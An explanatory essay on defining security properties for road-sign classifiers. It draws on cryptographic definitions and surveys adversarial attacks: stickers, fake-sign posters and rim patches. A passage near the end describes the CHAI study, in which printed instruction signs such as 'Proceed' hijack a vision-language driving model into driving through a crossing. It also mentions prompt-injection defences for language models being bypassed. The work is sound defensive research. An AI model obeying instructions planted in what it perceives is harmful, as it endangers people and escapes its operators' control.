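# What a Secure Road-Sign Classifier Must Guarantee: Stating Security Properties for Machine Perception

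## Road-sign recognition and the idea of a security property

Traffic-sign recognition identifies roadside signs from camera images so that a vehicle can act on them. The programs that do it learn from labelled photographs rather than from a programmer's description of each sign. Rain, glare or a bent pole can cause mistakes, which engineers treat as a reliability problem. When someone alters a sign on purpose, the problem is one of security, and it calls for a security property, which is a statement of what must remain true against every adversary with stated powers, whatever technique the adversary uses. Cryptographers have written such statements for encryption since the early 1980s. For road signs, the obvious candidate is that the machine never reads a sign differently from a person. This has no agreed formal meaning, and most of the work of stating the property is defining it formally.

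### From the camera to the brakes

A car approaches a stop sign at a junction. Its camera records the street, and the sign fills a small patch of the image. A detector finds the sign and crops out the patch. A classifier f takes the patch x and returns a label f(x), such as "stop", "yield" or a speed limit. A planner uses the label to decide what the car does, which in this case is to brake.

In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) use much the same chain as their running example. A camera produces an image file, a pre-processing step turns the file into an array of numbers between 0 and 1, the model returns a probability for each class of sign, and a last step turns the probabilities into a command to the brakes. This is a textbook simplification, and a manufacturer may merge some stages or add others, but it is good enough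 for locating errors.

The car can miss a sign, as when a stop sign is in plain view but the detector returns no patch, so f never runs. It can misread a sign, as when the detector passes on the right patch but f returns "yield". It can also detect a sign where there is none, as when the detector cuts out part of a red advertisement, f labels it "stop", and the car brakes on an open road. Missing or misreading a stop sign may send the car into the junction without stopping, and braking for a nonexistent one endangers whoever is driving behind.

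These failures belong to different components. Hanel and Stilla (2018) distinguish detection, which decides whether a patch shows a traffic sign or some other object, from recognition, which names the sign in a patch already known to show one. A guarantee about f alone therefore covers only misreading. Even a perfect f cannot correct for a sign that the detector missed. If f can return only sign names, it also has no correct label for an advertisement.

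### Photographs of signs, and an attacker

A common test bed for f on its own is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011) introduced in *The German traffic sign recognition benchmark* as a competition at a neural-network conference. It holds more than 50,000 photographs of signs in 43 classes, some much more common than others. As on real roads, the signs vary in distance, lighting, weather, rotation and how much other objects hide them. According to FMI Data Index's *The German Traffic Sign Benchmark*, each image contains exactly one sign with a border of about five pixels around it. GTSRB therefore tests only the naming of signs. A separate benchmark tests finding them, a task that Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues, in *Detection of traffic signs in real-world images*, describe as pinpointing a sign's location in a natural image.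 The close crop also removes information available to a driver, who, as Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) point out, has rich context and more than one view of the same sign.

The best classifier in the results table of INI, the Bochum institute that runs the benchmark, labels 99.71 per cent of the test images correctly. That figure is an average over ordinary photographs, and it carries over to the road only if the images there are similar. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, states the usual assumption that all examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. An attacker can violate both parts of this assumption, by presenting inputs that are nothing like the test images and by repeating any input that causes a mistake. The error rate of about 3 in 1,000 therefore applies to signs met at random, and does not limit how often an attacker who chooses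 the signs can make the classifier fail.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Goodfellow, who coined the term, prefers this definition but says the field has no standard one. Early papers used the term for imperceptibly altered inputs, but he also counts inputs that are not altered copies of others, such as a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He judges errors against correct behaviour rather than human perception, which is at best an approximation to it, since people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. He also counts inputs that the model labels correctly, as long as they were designed to fool it; otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 per cent by definition and could not be used to compare models.

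### Encryption as the model

Rogaway (2004) recalls in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that before 1982 his field was "all about schemes and attacks". Somebody proposed a cipher, others tried to break it, and confidence in it rested on clever people having failed so far. The field then adopted definitions, which in Rogaway's sense specify what the adversary may do and when the adversary has succeeded. Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* gives the textbook form as "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". A security property therefore contains a description of the adversary's powers and a guarantee that a specified break will not happen. It usually also needs assumptions, because the proof that a scheme meets the guarantee depends on something unproved.

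Getting the promise right is harder than it looks. Katz and Lindell have often asked students what secure encryption should mean, and the answers tend to come in the same order:

- No adversary can find the secret key. A scheme that ignores its key and sends the message in the clear would pass.
- No adversary can find the message. A scheme that reveals nine tenths of an employment contract would pass, even with the salary in the part it reveals.
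- No adversary can find any single character of the message. The scheme might still leak whether the salary is above 100,000 dollars.
- No adversary can learn anything meaningful. This is close, but "meaningful" has no definition, and what is meaningful changes from one application to the next.

The answer they accept is that no adversary can compute any function of the message from its encrypted form, the ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali (1984) had defined this idea precisely in *Probabilistic Encryption*. The definition is easiest to follow as a game between an adversary and a referee.

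1. The referee generates the keys and gives the adversary the encryption procedure, but not the secret needed for decryption.
2. The adversary picks two messages of equal length.
3. The referee tosses a fair coin to choose one of the two, encrypts it, and gives the adversary the ciphertext.
4. The adversary says which message it was.

Blind guessing wins half the time. The scheme is secure if no adversary with feasible computing power does noticeably better. In the version of Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, the condition takes one line:

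$$\Pr[\text{the guess is correct}] < \tfrac{1}{2} + n^{-c}$$

The adversary's advantage over a coin toss must be smaller than 1/n^c for every constant c > 0 once n is large enough, so it must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n², and every higher power. Here n is the security parameter, which sets the size of the keys, and the adversary is any circuit whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in n. Dodis and Ruhl require this for every pair of messages, while Goldwasser and Micali require only that no feasible search can find a pair that an eavesdropper could tell apart.

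The definition is strong because it rules out even telling two messages apart. Suppose an eavesdropper could learn from the ciphertext whether a salary exceeds 100,000 dollars. In the game, the adversary would submit one contract at 90,000 and another at 110,000, apply the same method, and win. A scheme on which nobody can win must therefore hide whether the salary exceeds 100,000 dollars. Goldwasser and Micali prove more generally that if a scheme is secure in this sense, whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about the message with the ciphertext, he can also compute without it.

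The definition does not mention letter frequencies, factoring or any other method of breaking codes, yet it rules out whole families of schemes. If a procedure always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, the adversary can encrypt the first of his two messages himself, compare the result with what the referee sent, and win every round. RSA, the best-known public-key system of the time, was deterministic in this way, and Goldwasser and Micali remark that such systems cannot meet their definition.

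Their own scheme uses random choices, so that each message has many possible encryptions. The receiver publishes a number N, the product of two large primes, and keeps the primes secret. To send a 0, the sender picks a random square modulo N (the remainder of some x² on division by N). To send a 1, the sender multiplies such a square by a published number that is not a square. Anyone who knows the primes can quickly tell squares from non-squares, but the scheme assumes that nobody else can do so efficiently for the numbers it uses. Their proof shows how to turn a winning adversary into a procedure for recognising squares, but does not show that no such procedure exists. The guarantee therefore depends on an unproven assumption in number theory, which mathematicians can study without knowing anything about encryption.

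### Limiting powers without listing methods

The adversary that Goldwasser and Micali described in 1984 is a passive line-tapper. He knows the encryption procedure and how likely each message is, sees the ciphertext, and can compute for a feasible length of time. He cannot ask anyone to decrypt other ciphertexts for him. Every definition needs limits like these on the adversary's powers, but none may restrict how he uses the powers he has. Katz and Lindell call this the "arbitrary adversary principle". They argue that nobody can foresee the strategies attackers will come up with, and that many people have wrongly thought they could.

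A security definition can also be wrong about the adversary's powers. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes that were proven secure and that engineers then put on smart-cards. The cards' power consumption fluctuated during encryption, and an attacker who measured it could work out the key. The proofs were correct, but the definition did not cover an adversary with access to the card's power supply. The definition still made it possible to locate the problem, and a revised one could take power measurements into account.

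Goodfellow recommends the same discipline for machine learning. One defines a game by stating what the attacker and defender can each do and which outcomes count against each of them. For a sign classifier, the definition has to specify at least what the attacker knows and what he can change. In the "white-box" case he has the full model, including its learned parameters, while in the "black-box" case he can't see inside it. He may be able to change the numbers that f receives directly, or only the physical sign in front of the camera. His aim also matters, since he may accept any wrong label or need "yield" in particular.

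A security guarantee can be based on a limit on the attacker's powers, for example that they can cover up to a tenth of the sign's face with anything they like. If the guarantee instead assumes a particular method, such as black and white stickers placed by a certain algorithm, a classifier that withstands that method may still be fooled by different stickers on the same tenth of the sign.

### The naive property

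We can now use this pattern to reexamine the sentence nearly everyone would write first: "The machine never reads a sign differently from a person." It is the right kind of claim because it states a guarantee without mentioning an attack. But it doesn't specify the adversary's powers, and five of its words need definitions before anyone could prove or refute it.

*Sign* could mean the metal plate at the junction, the light that reaches the camera lens, or the patch of pixels that f receives. The meaning chosen determines whether the property covers a stop sign on a poster, a sign under snow, or an array of pixels that no camera would produce.

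When we say that the classifier f *reads* a sign, we mean that it returns a label. For a driver, who can see the whole junction and has several seconds to look, reading a sign means something closer to knowing what to do. It is also unclear whether a system that declines to answer has read the sign.

The word *differently* requires a stated point of comparison. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot observe that if an attacker physically paints a yield symbol onto a stop sign, the model must recognise it as a yield sign. A rule that the answer must not change when somebody alters the sign would count that correct answer as a failure. The word also makes no distinction between minor and serious errors, although confusing two neighbouring speed limits is less serious than confusing "stop" with "yield".

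*Person* is the hardest of the five. In the encryption game, the referee always knows whether the adversary has won, because the referee tossed the coin. In a game about signs, the attacker presents a new picture, and somebody has to say what it shows. Goodfellow notes that researchers depend on human labellers for this, and that consulting them on every attack image is slow and expensive. It is also not obvious whom to consult, or what to do when two people disagree or all of them are wrong.

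That leaves *never*. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take about 10^7398 different values, so no amount of testing will establish a claim about all of them. The encryption definition avoids the word altogether: it tolerates lucky guesses and makes no promise against unlimited computers. Mądry, in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, proposes a substitute for classifiers. Ordinary training aims at a low expected loss, the average penalty for wrong answers over images x with correct labels y. He puts a maximum inside the average:

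$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \text{loss}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The set Δ contains the changes δ that the attacker may make, and the slide labels the formula "a security guarantee". The maximum represents an arbitrary adversary because it takes the worst allowed change, however the attacker might find it. The formula still averages over x, so a classifier can score well on this measure and yet misread a few particular signs every time.

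## Why resisting known attacks does not establish security

Mądry's formula uses the worst change in the set Δ, and nobody has a general way to find that change for a network of useful size. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that the problem is NP-hard even when the attacker may change the pixels only by a limited amount, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Researchers therefore run attack programs that search for a harmful change, and they report how often the classifier still answers correctly.

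Testing a classifier against attacks A₁ to Aₙ supports the claim that its accuracy stays above some threshold under those attacks. A security property states that no input in a set S causes a failure. Each attack is a search procedure, so the test does not establish the property for inputs in S that none of the attacks reached.

### What a measured attack bounds

Take a sign x with correct label y, and let S(x) be its perturbation set, the altered versions that the guarantee covers. Assume for the moment that none of these alterations changes what the sign ought to be read as. An attack A picks one member A(x) of the set. The accuracy under attack, Acc(A), and the robust accuracy, R, are then

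$$\text{Acc}(A)=\Pr[f(A(x))=y],\qquad R=\Pr[f(x')=y\ \text{ for every } x'\in S(x)]$$

R is the share of signs that no permitted alteration can make the classifier misread. Every sign that counts towards R also counts towards Acc(A), because A(x) is one of the alterations that R covers. It follows that

$$R\ \le\ \min\{\text{Acc}(A_1),\dots,\text{Acc}(A_n)\}$$

Suppose a classifier correctly reads all 1,000 of a tester's unaltered signs. The first attack makes it misread 100 of them, so R is at most 90 per cent. A second attack also succeeds on 100, of which 60 are new, and the upper limit falls to 84 per cent. A third attack causes no new errors. These results are consistent with an R of 84 per cent, 30 per cent or zero, and more attacks can only lower the upper limit.

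Gilmer and colleagues describe figures from attack tests as "potentially loose bounds (in the wrong direction)". An attack test gives an upper bound on how many signs are safe, but someone relying on the classifier needs a lower bound. To turn the test into a proof, the tester would have to try every member of S(x), which is easy if S(x) consists of fifty rotations of a picture but infeasible if it contains every possible sticker.

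### Stickers on stop signs, 2017 to 2019

Nearly all the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed allowed the attacker only a bounded change to the pixels of an image drawn at random. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (posted in 2017, published in 2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues instead put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier trained on American signs classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all the photographs they took in the laboratory and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they took from a moving car.

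A list of small pixel changes would not have included these stickers, which are large, plainly visible and confined to part of the sign. The misclassification still violates the naive property, because a driver looking at the sign still reads "stop".

Within months, Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They tested the altered stop signs on YOLO and Faster R-CNN, two standard detectors that have to find a sign in the whole scene before they can name it, and neither was fooled. The original experiment had cropped each image to the sign and resized it, which Lu and colleagues argued removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. They thought it would be hard to make a pattern that worked on a detector at all, and wrote that there was no evidence such patterns existed.

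The word "currently" in the title proved necessary, because in December 2017, two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry published a method that fooled both detectors. In 2018 the sticker group also attacked YOLO, and its stickers hid a stop sign outdoors in 63.5 per cent of frames. Lu and colleagues had been right about the signs and detectors they tested, and about the weakness of the original experiment. But their result was a claim of the first form, with n equal to one, and it could not support the broader conclusion they were tempted to draw.

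*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) later described printed speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a production car's recognition system in real driving. The paper presents this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier.

### Tests on four production cars

A test on one car is weak evidence about cars in general. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large comparison, on four 2023 and 2024 car models. They chose the three published sign-hiding attacks that had been shown to transfer between detectors: the sticker method of Eykholt's group and two later ones, from 2019 and 2022. Because the software in the cars is secret, they prepared each attack on two publicly available detectors and then tried it on the cars.

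Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits; one car does both. Testing six attacks on these five functions gave 30 combinations. The experimenters drove each one three times, at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in afternoon sun. In 28 of the 30, the car showed the correct sign every time. In the other two, it missed the sign every time, and both involved the same car's stop-sign function. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers when the attacks were moved to a different detector.

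Past results poorly predicted which attack would work. The 2022 method had the best published success rate on unfamiliar detectors, 89.8 per cent, and had once fooled an unnamed production car, but it failed on all four models. The sticker method had a published rate of 18.9 per cent, yet one version worked all three times.

The maker of one of the other three cars could truthfully say that its product resisted every attack in the study. That result would be encouraging but limited. An attack that works half the time still has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. All the tests took place in good light, at walking pace or slightly faster, and all of them tried to hide a sign rather than fake one. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure adds up the sales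 of five whole brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

#### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks did so badly and found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is out of view. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as though the sign was there, and kept the detection until they had passed that spot, however long that took. Ordinary object tracking drops a detection within about three seconds of losing sight of the object.

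This makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. It makes it easier to fake one, because a single success is enough. If the approach to the sign contains m such moments, and the attack succeeds at moment j with probability p_j, then

$$P(\text{hide})=\prod_{j=1}^{m}p_j,\qquad P(\text{fake})=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)$$

If an attack has a one-half chance of success at each of five moments, hiding a sign works about 3 per cent of the time and faking one works about 97 per cent of the time. A conventional test, which averages over video frames, would give 50 per cent for both.

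The correction can also be large for real attacks. When Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, the sticker method hid a stop sign in 56.8 per cent of frames on average. But between five and ten metres from the sign, it succeeded in only 10 per cent of frames, so a car that remembers earlier detections would have had many chances to detect the sign. The estimated success rate over the car's whole approach to the sign was 6.6 per cent. For the 2019 method, the estimates on unfamiliar detectors were 12.4 per cent for hiding a sign and 64.2 per cent for faking one.

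These estimates come from a model that treats the moments as independent. The same sticker in the same light probably tends to succeed or fail at several moments together, which would make hiding a sign easier than the formula implies and faking one harder. Memory also can't fully explain the results on the cars, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted all six altered stop signs, and the only car that was fooled did remember them.

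The road tests covered attacks that hide signs, which memory makes harder. They left out attacks that fake signs, even though memory makes those easier. A list of attacks can therefore omit the ones that a system's design helps.

### Logos, rims and printed commands

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to fake traffic signs with pictures that look like advertising logos or street art but are designed to make a recognition system report a particular sign. They printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres, at several angles and in sun, cloud and darkness. The detector reported the intended sign in 83.3 per cent of frames across all conditions. The lowest rate was 47.8 per cent, for the fake stop sign at night.

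Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars past the posters, ten times for each arrangement. One car was shown a fake 5 km/h limit and the other a fake warning of children crossing, and the false sign appeared on the car's display in 97 per cent of passes. In a driving simulator, the fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three fakes made by earlier methods never did. The simulated car recognised the new fake from much further away, which left it time to react. Ma and colleagues do not name the production cars, so outsiders cannot tell whether either was among those that had resisted Wang's hiding attacks. They list the small number of cars and sign types as a limitation.

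A list of known attacks from 2022 would have included some fake signs, but these were noisy patterns of pixels. A defence built to look for noise finds little of it in a plausible logo.

It's less clear whether the naive property covers this case. Taken literally, it applies only to how the machine reads *signs*, and a logo is not a sign. To include logos, it has to be extended to "the machine never reports a sign where a person sees none". Even then, whether it holds can depend on which person is looking. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether there was a real sign of the given type in each image. Only 90 per cent said yes for genuine signs, and 21 per cent said yes for the researchers' own pictures.

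In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed only a thin band around the sign's rim, which they coloured to blend in with the rest of the sign. On average the band took up less than a tenth of the image. They digitally altered 265 photographs from 53 classes of sign, all of which their four classifiers had read correctly. The attack's highest success rate was between 80 and 92 per cent of the images, depending on the classifier.

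The attack was less successful when the altered signs were printed. Ji and colleagues printed them on A4 sheets and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The classifier they had designed the patches for misread 78.3 per cent, and the other three misread between 43 and 52 per cent. The success rate fell with distance, and even 1.5 metres is a short distance for a driver. The researchers also cropped each photograph to the sign before giving it to the classifier, a step Lu and colleagues had objected to in 2017. The patches might well fail against a detector in a moving car.

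Earlier sticker attacks mostly covered the numbers or symbols in the middle of a sign, so a list based on them would have missed the rim. A limit on the attacker's powers, such as "any change to a tenth of the sign's face", would have included most of these rim patches even if no one had thought of them. The naive property also forbids the misreadings if people still read the altered signs correctly. That seems likely because the symbols are untouched, but Ji and colleagues measured only how similar the images were and left tests with people for later.

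Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, attacked a newer kind of system, in which a large vision-language model processes the camera image and decides in words what the vehicle should do. The attacker holds up or posts a sign with an instruction on it. In one example, pedestrians were crossing the road and the sign said "Proceed". The model stopped, as it should. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the model drove on.

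The researchers searched systematically for wordings and appearances that worked across many images of a scene. Their best success rates were 81.8 per cent on the driving model DriveLM and 95.5 per cent on a drone object-tracking system, both in simulation, and at least 87 per cent on a small real vehicle. The attacker did not need to see inside the model, but could query it beforehand and knew its standing instructions.

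A list of known attacks on a 43-class sign classifier would not have included this one, because such a classifier cannot follow written instructions. Researchers had already used printed text to confuse vision-language models about what was in a scene, but Burbano and colleagues report that those attacks had little success in taking over the vehicle's commands.

The naive property doesn't forbid this attack either. A person and the model both read the attacker's sign as "Proceed", but the person would not obey it. A car could therefore satisfy the naive property and still drive into a crossing full of people because a stranger held up a piece of card. More attack tests on sign classifiers would not have exposed this gap, because it is in the property itself.

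### The record of broken defences

Surviving a list of attacks is not good evidence that a defence is secure, because defences that survive at publication often fail later. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that just three papers by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye showed to be weaker than reported.

Many attack programs follow the gradient of the model's loss to find inputs that the model misclassifies. A defence can leave such a program stuck at a point where no small step increases the loss, even though the inputs that fool the model still exist. The defence then scores well until somebody tries a different search method. Gilmer and colleagues describe a symptom of this problem, which they call hardness inversion, in which the classifier appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. An attacker who knows the whole model can always attack as if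 he did not, so this result means that the stronger attack was badly run.

Testers began to design attacks for each defence they examined, but this helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry got around thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the inventors of each had tried to test it with tailored attacks. The same has since happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve defences against malicious prompts, most of them with success rates above 90 per cent, although the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero.

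Ma and colleagues found something similar with their fake signs. They tested three defences that search an image for hostile patches, and the attack still succeeded in 83, 58 and 44 per cent of cases. The defence that reduced the attack's success to 44 per cent also cut the detection of genuine signs to 4 per cent, which would make it useless in a car. A fourth defence, which checks whether the label fits the content of the image, caught the fakes without text but missed those with it.

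A defence's good score on its inventor's own tests has often been a poor guide to how well it would resist the next attacker. This record doesn't show that every defence will fail, because the people who broke these defences chose which ones to attack, and nobody has counted the defences that researchers failed to break and never wrote about.

### A defence measured against three attacks

Current work on signs still makes claims of the first form, which is fine if readers take them as such. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) presents a training method called LAMDA. During training, the network learns to match each picture of a sign with a written description of its class, such as an octagonal red sign that means a mandatory stop. The descriptions are discarded afterwards, so the finished classifier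 runs as fast as an ordinary one.

One study tested LAMDA and nine other defences against three attacks: artificial shadows, patches of light, and printed stickers of the kind Eykholt's group had used. The tests covered four network designs and two road-sign datasets, one of them GTSRB. Only LAMDA improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of attack, network and dataset. Accuracy on unaltered signs rose or held steady in nearly every case.

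A defence's ranking depends heavily on which attacks it is tested against. The figures below compare LAMDA with JPEG compression, which blurs fine detail before the image reaches the classifier. They cover only one network, ResNet-18, on GTSRB.

| Attack | No defence | LAMDA | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 75.8% | 79.4% | 71.1% |
| Shadow | 61.4% | 73.9% | 49.6% |
| Printed stickers | 50.4% | 54.8% | 59.2% |

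A tester who had tried only the stickers would have preferred JPEG compression, which does worse against shadows than no defence. LAMDA does well on all three rows, but the table does not show how it would do against a fourth attack, such as Ji's rim patches.

The attacks were also weaker than they could have been. MohajerAnsari and colleagues generated the altered images once, against two other networks, and tested every defence on the same images. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the attacker moved first, which gives the defender a significant advantage. An attacker with access to the LAMDA network could look for changes that fool it specifically, which would probably lower its 73.9 per cent accuracy under shadows. MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave such attackers to future work. They also exclude adversarial training, the most widely used defence, which trains a classifier on attacked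 images, because they compared only methods that train on clean images.

A small physical test was consistent with the main results. The researchers stuck two printed bars, covering about 19 per cent of the surface, on a 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. The four networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 of 16 with LAMDA. Despite this improvement, the networks with LAMDA still misread the sign in a quarter of cases, even though the attacker had prepared it without reference to the classifier being tested.

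### What attack tests are good for

Attack tests are still useful, and for many systems they are the only tests available. Wang and colleagues could not see the software in the cars they borrowed and rented, so they could not prove anything about it. But by putting signs in front of the camera, they found two altered stop signs that one production car missed every time, and they reported them to the manufacturer. Measuring accuracy on ordinary signs would not have revealed this failure.

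Tests against known attacks also take few resources, at least on a computer. Ma and colleagues generated one of their fake signs in 27 minutes on a single graphics processor. Tests with real cars take far more, which is why Wang and colleagues stopped at three runs per combination.

Attacks can also show what a system relies on. Ma and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the description they gave the image generator, then tested whether 100 people and a detector recognised the result as a stop sign. Without the text, only 19 per cent of people did, while the detector did in 82 per cent of cases. This suggests repairing detectors by training them to rely more on the lettering.

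An upper limit on robust accuracy is still useful. If a quick attack reduces a classifier's accuracy to 50 per cent, that is enough to show that it isn't ready for the road, without running a slower attack. If a mathematical proof also gives a lower limit, the true value lies between the two, and a small gap means that neither a stronger attack nor a tighter proof could change the estimate much.

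An attack can also refute a guarantee. If a manufacturer claims that no sticker covering a tenth of a sign's face can cause a misreading, one sticker that does so disproves the claim, however many others have failed. This works only if the manufacturer has specified which stickers the claim applies to and both sides accept that the classifier's answer was wrong.

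## Which answer counts as wrong: three formal definitions

To call a classifier's answer wrong, one has to compare it with something, and researchers have compared it with three different things. Let h be the classifier (the f of Mądry's formula), let c be the correct labelling, and suppose that an attacker turns a sign x into an altered sign x′. Who supplies c is a hard question in its own right, but for now assume that c gives the right answer for any picture. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare h(x′) with:

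- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The attack succeeds if the classifier's answer changes.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The attack succeeds if the answer differs from the original sign's correct label.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The attack succeeds if the answer is wrong for the sign as it now stands.

The corrupted-instance definition suits tasks where the aim is to recover an original from a damaged copy, such as reading a speed limit through snow. The error region is the set of all pictures that h gets wrong, and an attacker succeeds by moving a sign into it. Diochnos and colleagues use this definition by default, because it is the only one of the three that always guarantees that h has misread the altered picture. They define the error-region risk as

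$$\text{Risk}^{\text{ER}}_r(h,c)=\Pr_{x}\big[\text{some } x' \text{ within distance } r \text{ of } x \text{ has } h(x')\neq c(x')\big]$$

Here x is a sign drawn at random, and r limits how far the attacker may alter it, by whatever measure of distance the guarantee uses. At r = 0 the formula gives the ordinary error rate. Replacing c(x′) with c(x) gives the corrupted-instance risk, which equals 1 − R, where R is the robust accuracy. Attack tests give an upper bound on R. A harmful x′ counts in the formula if it exists, even if nobody could find it in a reasonable time. This makes the formula stricter than the definition of secure encryption, which covers only adversaries with feasible computing power.

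### Four outcomes for a "30" sign

Take a sign that says 30, so that c(x) = 30 in every row below.

| What happens | h(x) | h(x′) | c(x′) | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers leave the 30 legible, but h says 80 | 30 | 80 | 30 | failure | failure | failure |
| Paint makes a convincing 80, and h says 80 | 30 | 80 | 80 | failure | failure | no failure |
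| The same paint, but h still says 30 | 30 | 30 | 80 | no failure | no failure | failure |
| Harmless stickers, and h says 80 before and after | 80 | 80 | 30 | no failure | failure | failure |

A classifier that misreads a legible sign because of stickers is wrong under all three definitions. The definitions differ on the repainted sign. Under the error-region definition, a classifier that reads the new 80 is correct and one that still answers 30 is wrong, which is how Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot treated the stop sign with a yield symbol painted on it. The other two definitions give the opposite result. This disagreement depends on taking c to be the visible number. If c is instead the legal limit set by the road authority, which is still 30, then c(x′) = 30 and a classifier that answers 80 is wrong under every definition.

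The last row shows a weakness of the prediction-change definition, which a classifier can satisfy even when its answers are wrong. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that a trivial network can do this by always making the same incorrect prediction. For example, a classifier that answers "30" to every input has a prediction-change risk of zero at any r.

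Diochnos and colleagues also mention a hybrid definition, which counts a failure only if h(x′) differs from both c(x) and c(x′). When a 30 sign has been changed into an 80 sign, a classifier that outputs 80 does not fail under this definition, but neither does one that still outputs 30.

### When the definitions agree

The three definitions agree when two conditions hold. Initial correctness means that h(x) = c(x), so the classifier read the sign correctly before the attack. Truth proximity means that c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ within distance r, so no permitted alteration changes the sign's meaning. If truth proximity holds, comparing h(x′) with c(x) is the same as comparing it with c(x′), so the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. If initial correctness also holds, h(x) can replace c(x) in the comparison, and all three definitions agree.

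The conditions are still useful when they hold for only most signs. If truth proximity fails for a share τ of signs, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks differ by at most τ, because the two definitions agree on every other sign. If h also misreads a share μ of unaltered signs, the prediction-change risk differs from the error-region risk by at most τ + μ. For the best classifier on GTSRB, μ is about 0.3 per cent, so assuming initial correctness adds little to the bound. Nearly all the uncertainty is in τ, and a test set of labelled photographs contains no information about it.

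Ignoring τ for images seemed reasonable in 2018, when Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody wrote in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the definitions coincide in various natural settings, such as image classification.

### A simple problem where they disagree

Diochnos and colleagues measured how much the definitions can differ on a textbook learning problem called monotone conjunctions. Each input is a list of 100 features, each present or absent with equal probability. A hidden rule names some of the features, and the correct answer is "yes" only if all of those are present. The learner has to work out the rule from examples with their correct answers. The attacker may switch features on or off, and r is the number of switches.

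The learning algorithm Find-S starts with a rule that requires all 100 features. For each training example whose correct answer is "yes", it removes from the rule any features absent from that example. Suppose the real rule requires 20 features. A random example satisfies it about once in a million times, so the 7,232 training examples almost never include a "yes", and Find-S removes nothing. The resulting classifier still requires all 100 features, so it answers "no" to practically every input and is wrong on about one in a million.

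To change that "no" to a "yes", an attacker has to switch on every absent feature. Robustness, which Diochnos and colleagues define as the average number of switches needed, is therefore about 50 under both the prediction-change and the corrupted-instance definitions. But the attacker needs only about 10 switches to supply the missing features among the 20 that matter. The correct answer is then "yes" while the classifier still outputs "no", so error-region robustness is about 10. The other two definitions overstate robustness by a factor of five because they don't count an error when the correct answer changes and the classifier's answer stays the same, as when a sign classifier still outputs 30 for a sign repainted as 80.

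The other two definitions can also understate robustness. When the rule used eight features, Find-S learned it exactly in the experiments. No alteration can make a perfect classifier err, so its error-region robustness is infinite. Under the other two definitions, its robustness is only about four switches, the average number needed to change a correct "no" into a correct "yes".

The size of the gap depends on the learner. A second algorithm, which produces short rules, had nearly the same robustness under all three definitions once the real rule contained 20 or more features. Random lists of features are also very different from photographs, and switching ten features out of a hundred is not a small change. Still, the classifier that Find-S produced was almost perfect on ordinary inputs, so the choice of definition can matter even when accuracy on those inputs is high.

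### Why error-region risk is hard to measure

A benchmark supplies a label for each original photograph x but not for its altered versions, which are far too numerous to label. Wang, Webb and Rainforth call the error-region definition "typically not measurable" because these labels are missing, and they use the corrupted-instance definition instead.

An attack program can check whether h(x′) ≠ c(x) millions of times, because c(x) is one fixed label in the dataset. Checking whether h(x′) ≠ c(x′) would require either a person to label each x′ or a program that computes c, and such a program could replace h in the car.

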